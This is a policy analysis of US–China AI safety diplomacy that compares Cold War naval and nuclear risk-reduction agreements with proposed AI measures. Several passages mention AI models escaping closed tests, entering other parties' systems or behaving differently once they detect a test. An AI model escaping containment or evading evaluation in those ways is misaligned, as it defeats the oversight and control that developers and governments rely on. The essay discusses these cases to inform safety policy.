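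Under the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, a ship watching the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. It could not cut through their formation or get in the way of a carrier launching aircraft. Crews could not aim weapons at the other side's ships in a mock attack, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots had to approach ships with caution, and could not perform aerobatics over them or drop dangerous objects near them. Each navy normally had to announce hazardous activities, such as missile tests, three to five days ahead.

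The agreement also required captains to use international signals, and in its first year the two navies worked out extra ones. A captain could send a short code meaning, for example, "I am engaged in oceanographic operations" to explain why the ship had slowed down and was trailing a cable.

If a captain broke the rules, the other navy recorded the details and complained through the naval attaché in its capital. The two navies then discussed the year's incidents at a private meeting, which the two countries took turns hosting. They did not have to go through diplomats, and no court or inspector took part.

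Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review in May 1973, told his team not to posture or look for secrets. The Soviet delegation's luggage had gone missing on the way, and Weinel told its leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans hadn't finished searching the bags. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Alekseyev later praised Weinel's honesty. The review led to a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

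The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet forces of eight violations around the landing ship *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it might let the Soviets claim that the Americans had broken the agreement. The delegation went but declined the usual sightseeing (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The United States did delay a review by six months in 1985, after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany.

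### Whether dangerous encounters became rarer

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, and that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

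The two annual figures are weaker evidence than they look. Pedrozo took them from another article and doesn't explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. Other changes may also have contributed to the fall. Relations between the two governments were improving when they signed, and American forces were leaving Vietnam, where Soviet ships had often shadowed them. New international collision rules helped later, but they came into force only in 1977, too late to explain the early fall.

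Cases in which a complaint changed behaviour are more convincing. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck. The admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet said the harassment stopped after the Americans protested under the agreement. Lehman said that year that American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets had complained. These accounts come from American naval officials, who had reason to speak well of their own agreement, but Lehman admitted that his own side had needed correcting.

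The agreement worked less well when the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The 1972 rules covered the high seas, and a separate statement in 1989 settled when warships may pass through another country's coastal waters. The rules also did not stop Russian jets from buzzing the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in 2016. Moss suggests that fixed distances might now be worth adding, because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure.

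In an article for the Wilson Center, the Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing tension. That seems right, but the navies had mainly wanted to stop deliberately risking collisions, which they could do while remaining enemies.

### The centres and the launch notices

The downing of the airliner, the false alarm and a NATO exercise that Moscow feared was cover for an attack all happened within about ten weeks in autumn 1983. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), these events strengthened a proposal by senators Sam Nunn and John Warner for centres where the two countries could manage nuclear crises together. Warner had signed the 1972 agreement as navy secretary. The Soviets insisted on something narrower, and the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America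 and The Union of Soviet* (1987) gave the centres no role in managing crises.

The nuclear risk reduction centres send the notices that other agreements require. The American centre, in the State Department, and its counterpart, in the defence ministry in Moscow, both opened in April 1988. The two sides test the line every two hours. Because governments agree on the form of each notice beforehand, an official can send one without asking a minister.

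The fifth agreement gave the centres one of their main jobs, passing on notices of missile launches. The 1971 agreement had covered only missile tests aimed beyond a country's borders toward the other country, and the 1972 agreement had required warnings of danger at sea that did not have to mention a missile. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (U.S. Department of State, 1988) requires each side to announce every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the date, launch area and impact area. For a submarine launch, the launch area can be as broad as a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal where the submarine is.

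On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert while a military link from the Pentagon to Moscow was down. The deputy secretary of state used the centres to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Before Norway launched a research rocket in January 1995, it told Russia's foreign ministry, but the message never reached the officers watching for missiles. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether Russia was under attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have prevented the alarm. They admit there is little public evidence of how much the centres have reduced the risk of war. Gottemoeller is not a neutral judge, because she negotiated New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that gave the centres much of their work.

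From 2017 to 2022, the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center sent or received about 12,900 notices under New START but only 26 about cyber incidents. New START required notices of routine events, such as moving a missile, which gave officials daily practice. A channel reserved for AI emergencies would probably be used as rarely as the center was for cyber incidents, so its operators would need regular drills to stay ready.

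Routine messages also continued when relations collapsed. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia sent 891 New START notices and the United States sent 1,182, much as in earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both countries said they would continue to announce missile launches.

### American and Chinese rules at sea

The United States and China have tried to copy the 1972 agreement in stages. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for yearly private talks on safety at sea. American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War, according to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement did not include a signalling system. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao agreed to use a common set of signals. That November the two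 countries' defence ministers signed rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on mock attacks, and added rules for aircraft in 2015.

The United States and China now have most of the kinds of risk-reduction agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union had. But the Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

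The U.S. Naval Institute article offers several explanations. Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed for their national leaders, whereas defence ministries made the agreements with China, and Chinese leaders seem to feel free to override those agreements. The reviews with the Soviets were also private, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Today the Pentagon often publishes videos of close passes, which would make it hard for a Chinese admiral to admit fault.

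Pedrozo also points out that an agreement between navies would not have covered many of the people harassing American ships, because they were not in the navy. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag a cable that the surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to brake.

China cancelled military dialogues with the United States, including the maritime safety talks, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The United States had faced a similar choice in 1980, during a dispute with the Soviet Union, and treated the dispute as a reason to meet. Xi agreed to restore military contacts when he met Biden in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024.

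### Beijing's objection

American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence within 200 nautical miles of China's coast. Beijing wants them to leave, and the risk of a collision is one reason they might. If signals, rules and hotlines make these missions safer, Washington can send more of them, and China will have helped to protect an activity it considers hostile. Chinese leaders are similarly suspicious of hotlines. According to Fortune (2023), they think Americans want one to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. In an August 2023 paper on nuclear risks, China insisted that preventing crises should come before controlling them. By this reasoning, the United States could best prevent a crisis by keeping its ships and aircraft away from China's coast.

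American officials reply that the law of the sea allows military surveillance missions in the 200-mile zone where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals, while China says its rights there go further, according to Marine Link. The Americans also argue that they will continue the missions anyway, so the only question is whether an accident leads to a fight. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that the difficulty of reaching the Chinese military in a crisis was "really dangerous".

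The Chinese argument is logical, but it has little support from experience. The 2001 collision near Hainan killed a Chinese pilot and deprived the United States of the use of a valuable aircraft, yet American surveillance flights resumed about a month later. Close passes are less dangerous than a collision, so they probably won't end the flights either.

The Soviet Union also disliked American surveillance, which is partly why it wanted fixed distances. But its ships followed American ones and patrolled off American coasts, so the rules protected both navies. With China, the rules mainly protect Americans, because Chinese forces rarely operate near the American mainland. Pedrozo suggested in 2012 that China might change its mind as its navy grew. China now has three aircraft carriers and more warships than the United States, but it still objects to the surveillance flights.

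Some Americans also oppose such agreements. Pedrozo feared that Beijing would use negotiations to win limits on surveillance, and Pacific Forum (2022) warned that another hotline would give "false hope" of settling disputes faster in a crisis.

### What carries over to AI

Beijing's objection is weaker for accidents with AI models. Laboratories in both countries could lose control of a model, and a warning about an escaped model does not protect American patrols that China wants to stop. The objection would return if the talks covered AI in reconnaissance or hacking, because Chinese officials could again ask why China should make American operations safer.

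The US–Soviet agreements also depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. When two crews nearly collided, both saw what happened, and each worked for a government that could punish them. If a company's AI model escapes, one or both governments may not know what happened, and the people responsible may not work for a government that can punish them.

| | In the US–Soviet agreements | With AI | What carries over | What does not |
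|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observability** | Both crews saw an encounter, and sensors could detect a missile launch | A victim may notice an intrusion, but often only the developer knows of an escape | Private reviews of intrusions that both sides have recorded | Confidence that the other side will notice an unreported accident |
| **Number of actors** | Two armed forces with clear chains of command | Many laboratories, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model | One office in each government to send and receive warnings | Rules that reach everyone who could cause an incident |
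| **Speed of change** | Ships and missiles changed over years, so the 1972 rules lasted for decades | New models appear every few months, and an incident can spread within hours | Lists of required notices that the two sides can amend, as in 1987 | Fixed technical definitions, and reviews only once a year |
| **Role of private firms** | Small, because governments owned the ships and weapons | Large, because companies run the models and hold the evidence | Standard forms that a company could fill in quickly | The assumption that a government knows about its own side's accidents |
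| **Balance of strength** | Roughly equal, with each navy harassing the other | American companies lead by months, and Washington restricts China's chips | Equal duties to warn, which cost both sides little | Limits that would fix one side's lead in place |

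## Proposed next agreements and how feasible they are

Washington and Moscow mostly kept their risk-reduction agreements because these cost little and helped both of them. Four questions help to judge whether a new agreement between Washington and Beijing would be as practical:

- Would both countries gain from it?
- Would anyone notice if one of them broke it?
- Could they carry it out without revealing secrets?
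- Would it survive a quarrel over chips or Taiwan?

Such quarrels could easily recur. In Shenzhen, Xi told the Americans to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Xinhua. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips remained unsettled. Governments often show anger by cancelling meetings, so an agreement is more likely to last if companies or duty officers can carry it out under written rules.

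### What rivals can safely share

Joint safety work can backfire even when both sides are sincere. Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They then discussed how far each applies to four kinds of technical work.

They found two kinds of work easier to share. One is research on ways to verify claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. The developer already knows whether the claim is true, so a rival learns little from this research about building better models. The other is shared procedures, which mostly record what both sides already know.

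Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety research can also train models. Evaluations are also riskier because testers' techniques can improve a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. In verification, a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly designed tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

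These ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. The study also doesn't compare the benefits of each kind of work, so a subject it rates as safe could still be of little use.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects shared by 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which they read in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed. Two of them independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, then settled disagreements by discussion.

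The documents overlapped less on remedies than on risks. The overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting outside groups, moderate on testing, outside audits and registration, and weak on liability and disclosure. Both countries wanted tests before and after release, but they tested for different things. American documents stressed weapons and hacking. In its tests, one Chinese state-linked institute grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content.

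The American half of this comparison relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. Chinese practice has also probably moved closer to American practice since the comparison was made. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now uses some of the same evaluation methods as American and British testers.

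*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) instead measured which words appear together in AI governance texts from 2023 to 2025. Safety was most closely tied to "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, while *anquan* (safety or security) was most closely tied to "stability" and "testing" in the Chinese texts. Testing therefore looks like a reasonable subject to start with. Neither study can show what officials would accept.

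### A common scale for AI incidents

The two governments need a shared idea of how serious an accident is before they can agree on which accidents to report. Yuyuan Tantian has proposed a shared scale, and Bucknall and colleagues recommend a common definition of an AI incident. At a Brookings discussion on 6 October, Kyle Chan suggested that the two sides could start with cases already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

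Officials from both countries could try this with little effort by separately grading the accidents of 2026 and comparing their grades. Level 1 could mean that a model broke the rules inside a closed test, level 2 that it escaped the test, level 3 that it entered somebody else's systems, and level 4 that it did serious harm. The OpenAI escape in September would probably be a 2, and the entry into the Australian Medicare service a 3. If Chinese officials gave the September escape a 3 because the company's kill switch had failed, the two sides would discover their disagreement before an emergency.

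A government might understate its own accidents, which has been a problem with the nuclear industry's international scale of 0 to 7. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 as a 4, then raised the rating to 5 and, a month after the accident, to 7. This was partly because early information was poor, as it would also be with a runaway model. The two governments could label every first rating as provisional and set a date for revising it. That wouldn't expose an accident that only the developer knew about, but it would make a dishonest rating of a known accident harder to defend.

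### Testing before release

At the Brookings discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested subjects for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants, including how to test for loss of control, how to test a model that behaves differently once it detects a test, and how to build closed environments that a model cannot escape. After the September escape, American laboratories have as much reason as Chinese ones to learn how to build such environments.

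Officials would exchange written procedures and discuss what had gone wrong with them. The main drawback is that either side might give away useful techniques, though each could limit that risk by withholding its most sensitive methods. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic, partly because the two sides lack the data that arms control needs.

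However, exchanging methods doesn't make any company use them. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and therefore wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

A modest minimum agreement would require each developer to test its models for an agreed list of dangers, keep the results and show them to its own government before release. China could build on its existing rules for generative AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* examines how Beijing could extend them to require tests for dangerous abilities, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In the United States, a federal requirement is unlikely soon because Trump opposes regulation.

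American companies would object that they might lose weeks on every release while Chinese competitors only pretended to test. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because outsiders can test them. The two countries could therefore exchange testing methods now, but shared testing duties will probably have to wait.

### Contact between the testing institutes

Staff at CAISI and at the institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association would use these methods. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments strengthen their official dialogue on testing, and Chan and Sheehan both hoped the November exchange would lead to a regular, structured dialogue. As an example of closer cooperation between allies, Bucknall and colleagues cite the American and British institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.

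Washington and Beijing could begin with a less sensitive project, in which CAISI and a Chinese institute run the same published test on the same open-weight model and compare results. They could use public software such as the British institute's Inspect. If one institute found a dangerous ability that the other had missed, they could look for the reason without discussing any secret model. The project would take a few specialists some weeks.

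American critics could reasonably fear that Chinese testers would learn more than they taught. But the work would use only public models and tools, and much knowledge already passes between the two countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Politics is a bigger problem, because CAISI publishes unflattering assessments of Chinese models and either government could easily cancel a visit in anger. Chan thinks official talks matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", but this also means that China's leaders can stop them from taking part. The institutes could protect some of the work by agreeing to exchange results in writing when they couldn't meet.

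### Screening DNA orders

A joint standard for suppliers of synthetic DNA would build on screening rules the Trump administration already wants in the United States. Trump's 2025 AI plan would require federally funded research institutions to buy from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The plan would also set up a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed a joint standard to the other. A 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization already covers screening and could serve as a draft.

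Officials would have to agree on the shortest piece of DNA that suppliers must check, how suppliers should verify customers, and whom suppliers should tell about suspicious orders. Suppliers would pay for software and for staff to review doubtful orders, and some honest customers would wait longer.

Breaches would be unusually easy to find because investigators can place test orders. In an exercise approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six sent the fragments, so voluntary screening was evidently weak.

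AI may weaken screening further. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After software companies patched their products, these caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. A fixed standard would therefore soon be out of date, but suppliers in both countries could receive the same patches, provided these were shared without publicising the gaps.

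### Protecting model weights from thieves

A criminal who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about such theft in both countries' documents and recommend that the official dialogue include a group on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards that describe how well a company must protect its weights but don't reveal its defences.

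The United States and China could start by asking their AI companies to reach the third of five levels of security for model weights that RAND defined in 2024. The third level should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while the fifth should stop the most capable states. Independent testers would try to break in. Neither government would have to promise to stop spying on the other. The companies would bear the expense of restricting access to weights and watching their own staff more closely.

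Americans may object to discussing this with a government whose companies they accuse of copying American models. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report such accusations of theft, along with mistrust, as part of the background to the talks. But RAND's levels are already public, so discussing only those would teach Beijing little, and American companies could protect themselves better than the standard required.

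It is less clear that an agreement would add much. Leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and published weights don't need protection from theft, so the standard would mostly protect American models. Washington can protect those by itself. Both countries would benefit more if Beijing restricted access to China's best models, as it has reportedly considered doing.

### Nuclear warning and command systems

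Washington and Beijing could extend their 2024 nuclear statement to early warning by adopting the broader wording that the United States, Britain and France used in 2022. In December 2025 most UN members backed a resolution that asked for something broader still, but neither Washington nor Beijing supported it. Officials would have to agree on a sentence and explain in general terms how people check a machine's warning. The promise would require little change if both armed forces already intended to keep people checking warnings. Like the 2024 statement, it would be impossible to verify but useful to opponents of full automation.

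A promise not to attack the other side's nuclear command systems (NC3) would go further. Former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz have argued for years that nuclear powers should not launch cyberattacks on such systems. Both countries would gain, because a leader whose command systems suddenly failed might assume a nuclear attack was coming.

Generals would object that many of the same satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces. American warning satellites also detect conventional missiles, and in a war over Taiwan, a Chinese commander might want to blind them for that reason alone. A list of protected systems would help settle what was forbidden, but an enemy might use it to choose targets. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities every January since 1992, through several crises, under an agreement not to attack them. Those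 facilities, however, are mostly large, fixed sites.

A short promise without a list would avoid revealing secrets but leave room for argument. A state that found foreign code in its warning system would also struggle to tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. The promise might restrain hackers in peacetime, when they can take their time, more than commanders in a war.

There may be an opening for talks. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks after meeting in China on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). If Russia joined a promise about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), China could agree with the United States without taking a different position from Russia.

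### A mutual slowdown

A cap on frontier training, or a pause, would require far more of both countries than anything above. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed one version called Plan A. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the enforcement and verification measures in eight proposed international agreements, one of which lists about a hundred such measures.

Inspectors would have to know where the chips are, who uses them and what for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks for all three that the United States could introduce in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement.

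Finding a secret training run would still be hard. A three-month run of 10^26 operations would need about 30,000 H200 chips, which might draw 40 megawatts with their servers and cooling. Satellite images could show a building of that size, but many ordinary data centres use as much power, and the images wouldn't show what the chips were calculating. A country could also split the work between several sites.

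Better algorithms would let a country advance its AI without breaking a limit on chips. A lasting pause might therefore have to restrict research too, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors could check compliance. It also warns that research on verification could give evaders a guide. AI research can be done on a small number of computers, so inspectors would need extensive access to laboratories that both countries treat as strategic.

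The cost of monitoring could decide whether a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a voluntary pause between two powers. In that model, halving the cost would let the pause last almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out a pause from the start. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the difference is a good reason to fund verification research now, especially since rivals can share it fairly safely.

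Better inspections alone wouldn't persuade Washington. In September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official who believes this would have to be almost certain of detecting cheating before accepting a pause.

### The proposals in order of feasibility

The ranking below is a judgement based on the four questions and how much each step would require of the two governments. "Within a year" means that officials could agree on a first version by the end of 2027, though some companies might not be following it by then.

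| Rank | Step | Would both gain? | Would a breach show? | Would secrets stay safe? | Would it survive a quarrel? | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint standard for screening DNA orders | Yes | Yes, through test orders | Mostly | Probably, because suppliers do the work | Within a year |
| 2 | Common scale for AI incidents | Yes | Only for accidents that others know about | Yes | Probably, once written down | Within a year |
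| 3 | Exchange of written testing methods | Yes | Yes, if one side sends nothing useful | Mostly | Doubtful | Within a year |
| 4 | Contact between testing institutes | Yes | Yes, if one side stops | Yes, with public models | Probably not | Within a year |
| 5 | Human control extended to early warning | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, as a published promise | After more trust |
| 6 | Minimum duties for developers before release | Yes | Yes for open models, rarely for closed ones | Mostly | Probably, once in each country's law | After more trust |
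| 7 | Protection of weights against criminals | Mainly the United States | Rarely, unless thieves use or sell the weights | Mostly | Doubtful | After more trust |
| 8 | No attacks on NC3 systems | Yes | Sometimes, but the purpose may be unclear | Yes, without a list of systems | Doubtful in a war over Taiwan | After much more trust |
| 9 | Cap on frontier training or a pause | Only if both fear the danger enough | Not reliably | No, with current methods | Probably not | After more trust and new technology |

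## Whether the talks are worth having

Most of the steps in that ranking require the two governments to keep talking, but three years of talks have produced little except documents. The table separates wording the governments agreed on, mechanisms officials have used, and behaviour that changed as a result.

| Outcome | Words agreed | Machinery working | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva dialogue, May 2024 | No shared text | One meeting, then nothing | None known |
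| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Yes, the same sentence from both | None | None known |
| Protocol against misuse, May 2026 | US account only | None known | None known |
| 2026 dialogue, announced in September | Yes, in nearly matching texts | One discussion in New York, no confirmed session since | None known |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, in principle | None known | None known |
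| Human involvement in military AI decisions, November 2026 | US account only | None known | None known |

Three outcomes count as agreed words because both governments published almost the same text. The misuse protocol and the military understanding would also count if Beijing confirmed what Bessent said.

There is little evidence that the incident channel or the technical talks are operating yet. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. A day later, MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, wrote that officials had scheduled technical discussions before the Shenzhen summit, but there is no known public record that these took place. The Asia Society analysis had warned that without capable agencies, leaders would get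 "a channel rather than a process", but they are not yet known to have either.

Some behaviour in China has changed, but no public evidence connects the changes with the talks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's, according to the Carnegie Endowment. MacCarthy also points to a new report on frontier AI by a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator. The report assesses risks in much the same terms as Western specialists do. Chinese scientists and regulators had their own reasons for this work, such as the abilities of the latest models.

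Diplomacy may have become a little faster. The sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, while Beijing confirmed the incident channel six days after Bessent proposed it. But the governments could agree on the channel quickly because they left almost everything about it undecided.

### The case for talking

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, values the talks mainly as a source of information. According to Chow, she said in July that they are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She added that if Americans stopped talking, they would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. That argument may persuade American hawks, but it would also give Chinese officials who heard it good reason to say less.

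A Bloomberg column republished by Jewish World Review argues that each government needs to know enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". Both sides could accept this argument.

The talks have produced some information of this kind, though it is hard to interpret. Sullivan and Remler both dealt with Chinese officials in 2024, but they disagree about how seriously Beijing took AGI. The presidents were blunter in May 2026. Trump told reporters he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American ones, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

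Another argument for the talks is that officials should get to know each other before a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. US experience with Moscow supports this argument. American and Soviet leaders used their hotline dozens of times, and in 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises", according to War on the Rocks.

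Experience with Beijing is much less encouraging. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says the two governments announced a presidential telephone link in April 1998, but calls went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing a year later. The defence ministries' line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so it would be useless if a model were spreading through a network. Logogram sees these failures as a reason to build a separate AI line with specialist staff. A sceptic could equally expect the new line to go unanswered. Specialists who already knew their counterparts might be more willing to reply, but the two countries haven't yet tried this with AI.

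Advocates also hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. Sullivan argues that nothing can replace direct dialogue between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test that August. The hotline may have contributed little to the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting the two agreements. Between the United States and China, only the nuclear statement could have grown out of an earlier round of AI talks, and that link is doubtful.

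Some Chinese authors also support the talks. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, they argue that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States can lead other countries towards effective rules.

The last argument for the talks is that they take little time and effort. The Geneva meeting occupied about 18 officials for seven hours. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that neither country is ready to slow down but think the two still have plenty to discuss. A government would give up more if it made concessions to get the other side to talk, but neither is known to have made any for the AI talks.

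### The case against

McGuire, the former National Security Council official, makes the most detailed case against expecting much from Beijing. He supports a dialogue if it deals only with safety and if Washington tightens its chip controls at the same time.

**Relief from export controls.** McGuire thinks Beijing sees AI dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the Geneva meeting who said the Chinese refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its export controls, which is a harsher account than most. But according to the published readouts, the Chinese delegates described their own approach to AI risk.

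The best reply is that Beijing has not obtained relief from chip controls through AI talks. According to the Atlantic Council, it didn't even raise the controls at the May 2026 summit. Washington did loosen its rules on the H200 chip, but through trade bargaining before the AI talks resumed, and it has since tightened other rules. There is good evidence that Beijing wants relief and has sometimes used AI talks to ask for it, but none that the talks have weakened the controls.

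The related fear that China would use talks to gain time makes sense only if Americans wait while their diplomats talk, and they have not waited. In November, MacCarthy listed three measures in the Senate's defence bill that would further restrict China's access to chips or chipmaking equipment.

McGuire considers China's record on arms control poor. He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. According to *MAD problem*, Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, suggests that Beijing's stated worries about AI are only for show. Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a while after the 2015 cyber agreement and then revived, which partly supports these critics.

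Chinese officials could answer that Washington has gone back on its own commitments, such as the Iran nuclear deal. Negotiators would do better to choose promises that each side benefits from keeping. Doubts about Chinese compliance are a strong argument against agreeing to cap AI training, but a much weaker one against agreeing to warn each other of accidents.

There is little evidence yet on whether the two governments keep promises about AI in particular. The first such promise with a date was the exchange due in November. If it never took place, both governments missed the date, so the failure wouldn't show that Beijing is less reliable.

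If the United States exchanges tests for dangerous AI abilities with China, it could help China build those abilities. In a July article, the Carnegie Endowment called such exchanges "delicate but doable" and suggested sharing methods that would make a model, for example, 25 per cent safer but only 2 per cent more capable. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a 2 per cent gain is worth about three and a half days of progress.

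Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely. Still, Chinese laboratories have less to learn than they did in 2024, if Clark's comparison is right. The two governments are not known to have exchanged any test methods, so the talks have probably not leaked any. The Trump administration's main complaint is that Chinese companies copy American models by training on their answers, which they can do whether or not officials meet. It threatened sanctions over this shortly before Xi's September visit, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

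People may believe that a dialogue protects them when it doesn't. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that even if the Chinese military answered the phone in a crisis, calls could help prevent accidental escalation but not deliberate escalation.

In September 2026, the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* announced the "creation" of a channel like the nuclear hotline, but the governments had only agreed to establish one. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) cited analysts who thought the new AI channel might be the most consequential result of the visit.

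This objection has better support than the other three, but it is a reason for more candour rather than fewer talks. The two governments could say publicly whether the line works, which office answers it and when they last tested it.

### Whether small talks crowd out stronger limits

Some researchers have nearly the opposite worry and think AI is so dangerous that the two countries need to slow down or accept enforceable limits. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

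Someone who wants strong limits could reasonably fear that modest talks do harm, though neither of these proposals depends on that claim. Presidents have little time for AI, and a hotline lets them say they have dealt with it. A negotiator who is also protecting a tariff truce may avoid the kind of threat Salib has in mind.

The 1963 test ban gives this fear some historical support. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Radioactive fallout had been a major reason for public opposition to testing, and much of that opposition faded once the tests moved underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Countries did not adopt a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. But the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on a full ban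 in 1963, partly because they couldn't settle how many inspections to allow, so rejecting the partial treaty might have left them with no ban at all.

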